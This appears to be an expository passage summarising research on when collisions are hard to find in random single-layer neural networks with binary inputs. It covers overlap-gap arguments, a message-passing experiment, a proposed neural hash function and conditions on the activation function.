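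Two binary inputs differ by 0, 2 or −2 in each coordinate, and a matrix of random real numbers has, with probability one, no non-zero null vector of this form. We therefore can't create a collision by adding a null vector of the matrix, as we could with continuous inputs. Collisions arise only because the activation function reduces each entry of the matrix-vector product to a single bit, and the difficulty of finding them depends on that function.

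*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with the usual roles of data and weights reversed. The matrix holds m fixed data points and the binary inputs are the network's weights, so a collision is two sets of weights that produce the same labels on all m points. The activation function is a square wave, which switches between 1 and −1 at regular intervals.

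If the wave switches very rapidly, two unrelated inputs agree on each output with probability one half. There are roughly 2²ⁿ pairs of inputs, and each collides with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so we expect about 2²ⁿ⁻ᵐ collisions. Collisions between unrelated inputs therefore exist until m reaches about 2n, although counting guarantees collisions only when m is less than n. Exhaustive searches with n between 14 and 24 agreed closely with the paper's more general formula.

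Finding these collisions seems to be much harder. When m exceeds about 0.77n, no five collisions can all have a certain intermediate similarity to one another. Because of this "overlap gap", any algorithm whose answer changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly will fail, since its answers would have to pass through the forbidden similarities as the matrix gradually changed. Many of the best known algorithms for such problems are stable in this way.

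Benedetti and colleagues tested one of them, a message-passing algorithm, with a slower wave. They predict a gap for this wave from about m = 0.9n, but the algorithm stopped finding collisions at about m = 0.15n. This early failure is only indirect evidence that collisions are hard to find, because the algorithm looks for a partner for a fixed random input, while someone looking for any collision may choose both inputs.

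Inputs that differ in very few coordinates can collide even when m is much larger than n. To exclude such pairs, Benedetti and colleagues put an error-correcting code in front of the layer, so that any two permitted inputs differ in many coordinates. They propose using the code and layer together as a hash function, which produces short fingerprints of data. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

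The follow-up, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, explains more generally when collisions are easy to find. Its algorithm for activation functions that are constant above a threshold, mentioned earlier, gives two inputs opposite signs on an initial block of coordinates and matching signs on the rest. It chooses the matching signs to push all m results above the threshold.

By a rough calculation, well-chosen signs raise the average result by about √(n/m). The matrix entries have a typical size of 1/√n, and each of the n signs adds about 1/√m of that size. The threshold must be well below √(n/m) for the algorithm to work. With the signs reversed, the same method should find two binary inputs that switch off every unit of a random ReLU layer with few outputs.

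Collisions are hard to find only if the activation function keeps switching sign over a range wider than √(n/m). For such a function with enough randomly placed switches, the paper proves that any algorithm that fixes the coordinates one at a time, without looking at later columns of the matrix, has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a fixed fraction of their coordinates. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use the whole matrix at once, for which hardness is only conjectured. For some simpler activation functions, such as one that only indicates whether a result is close to zero, neither an efficient algorithm nor a proof of hardness is known over part of the range.
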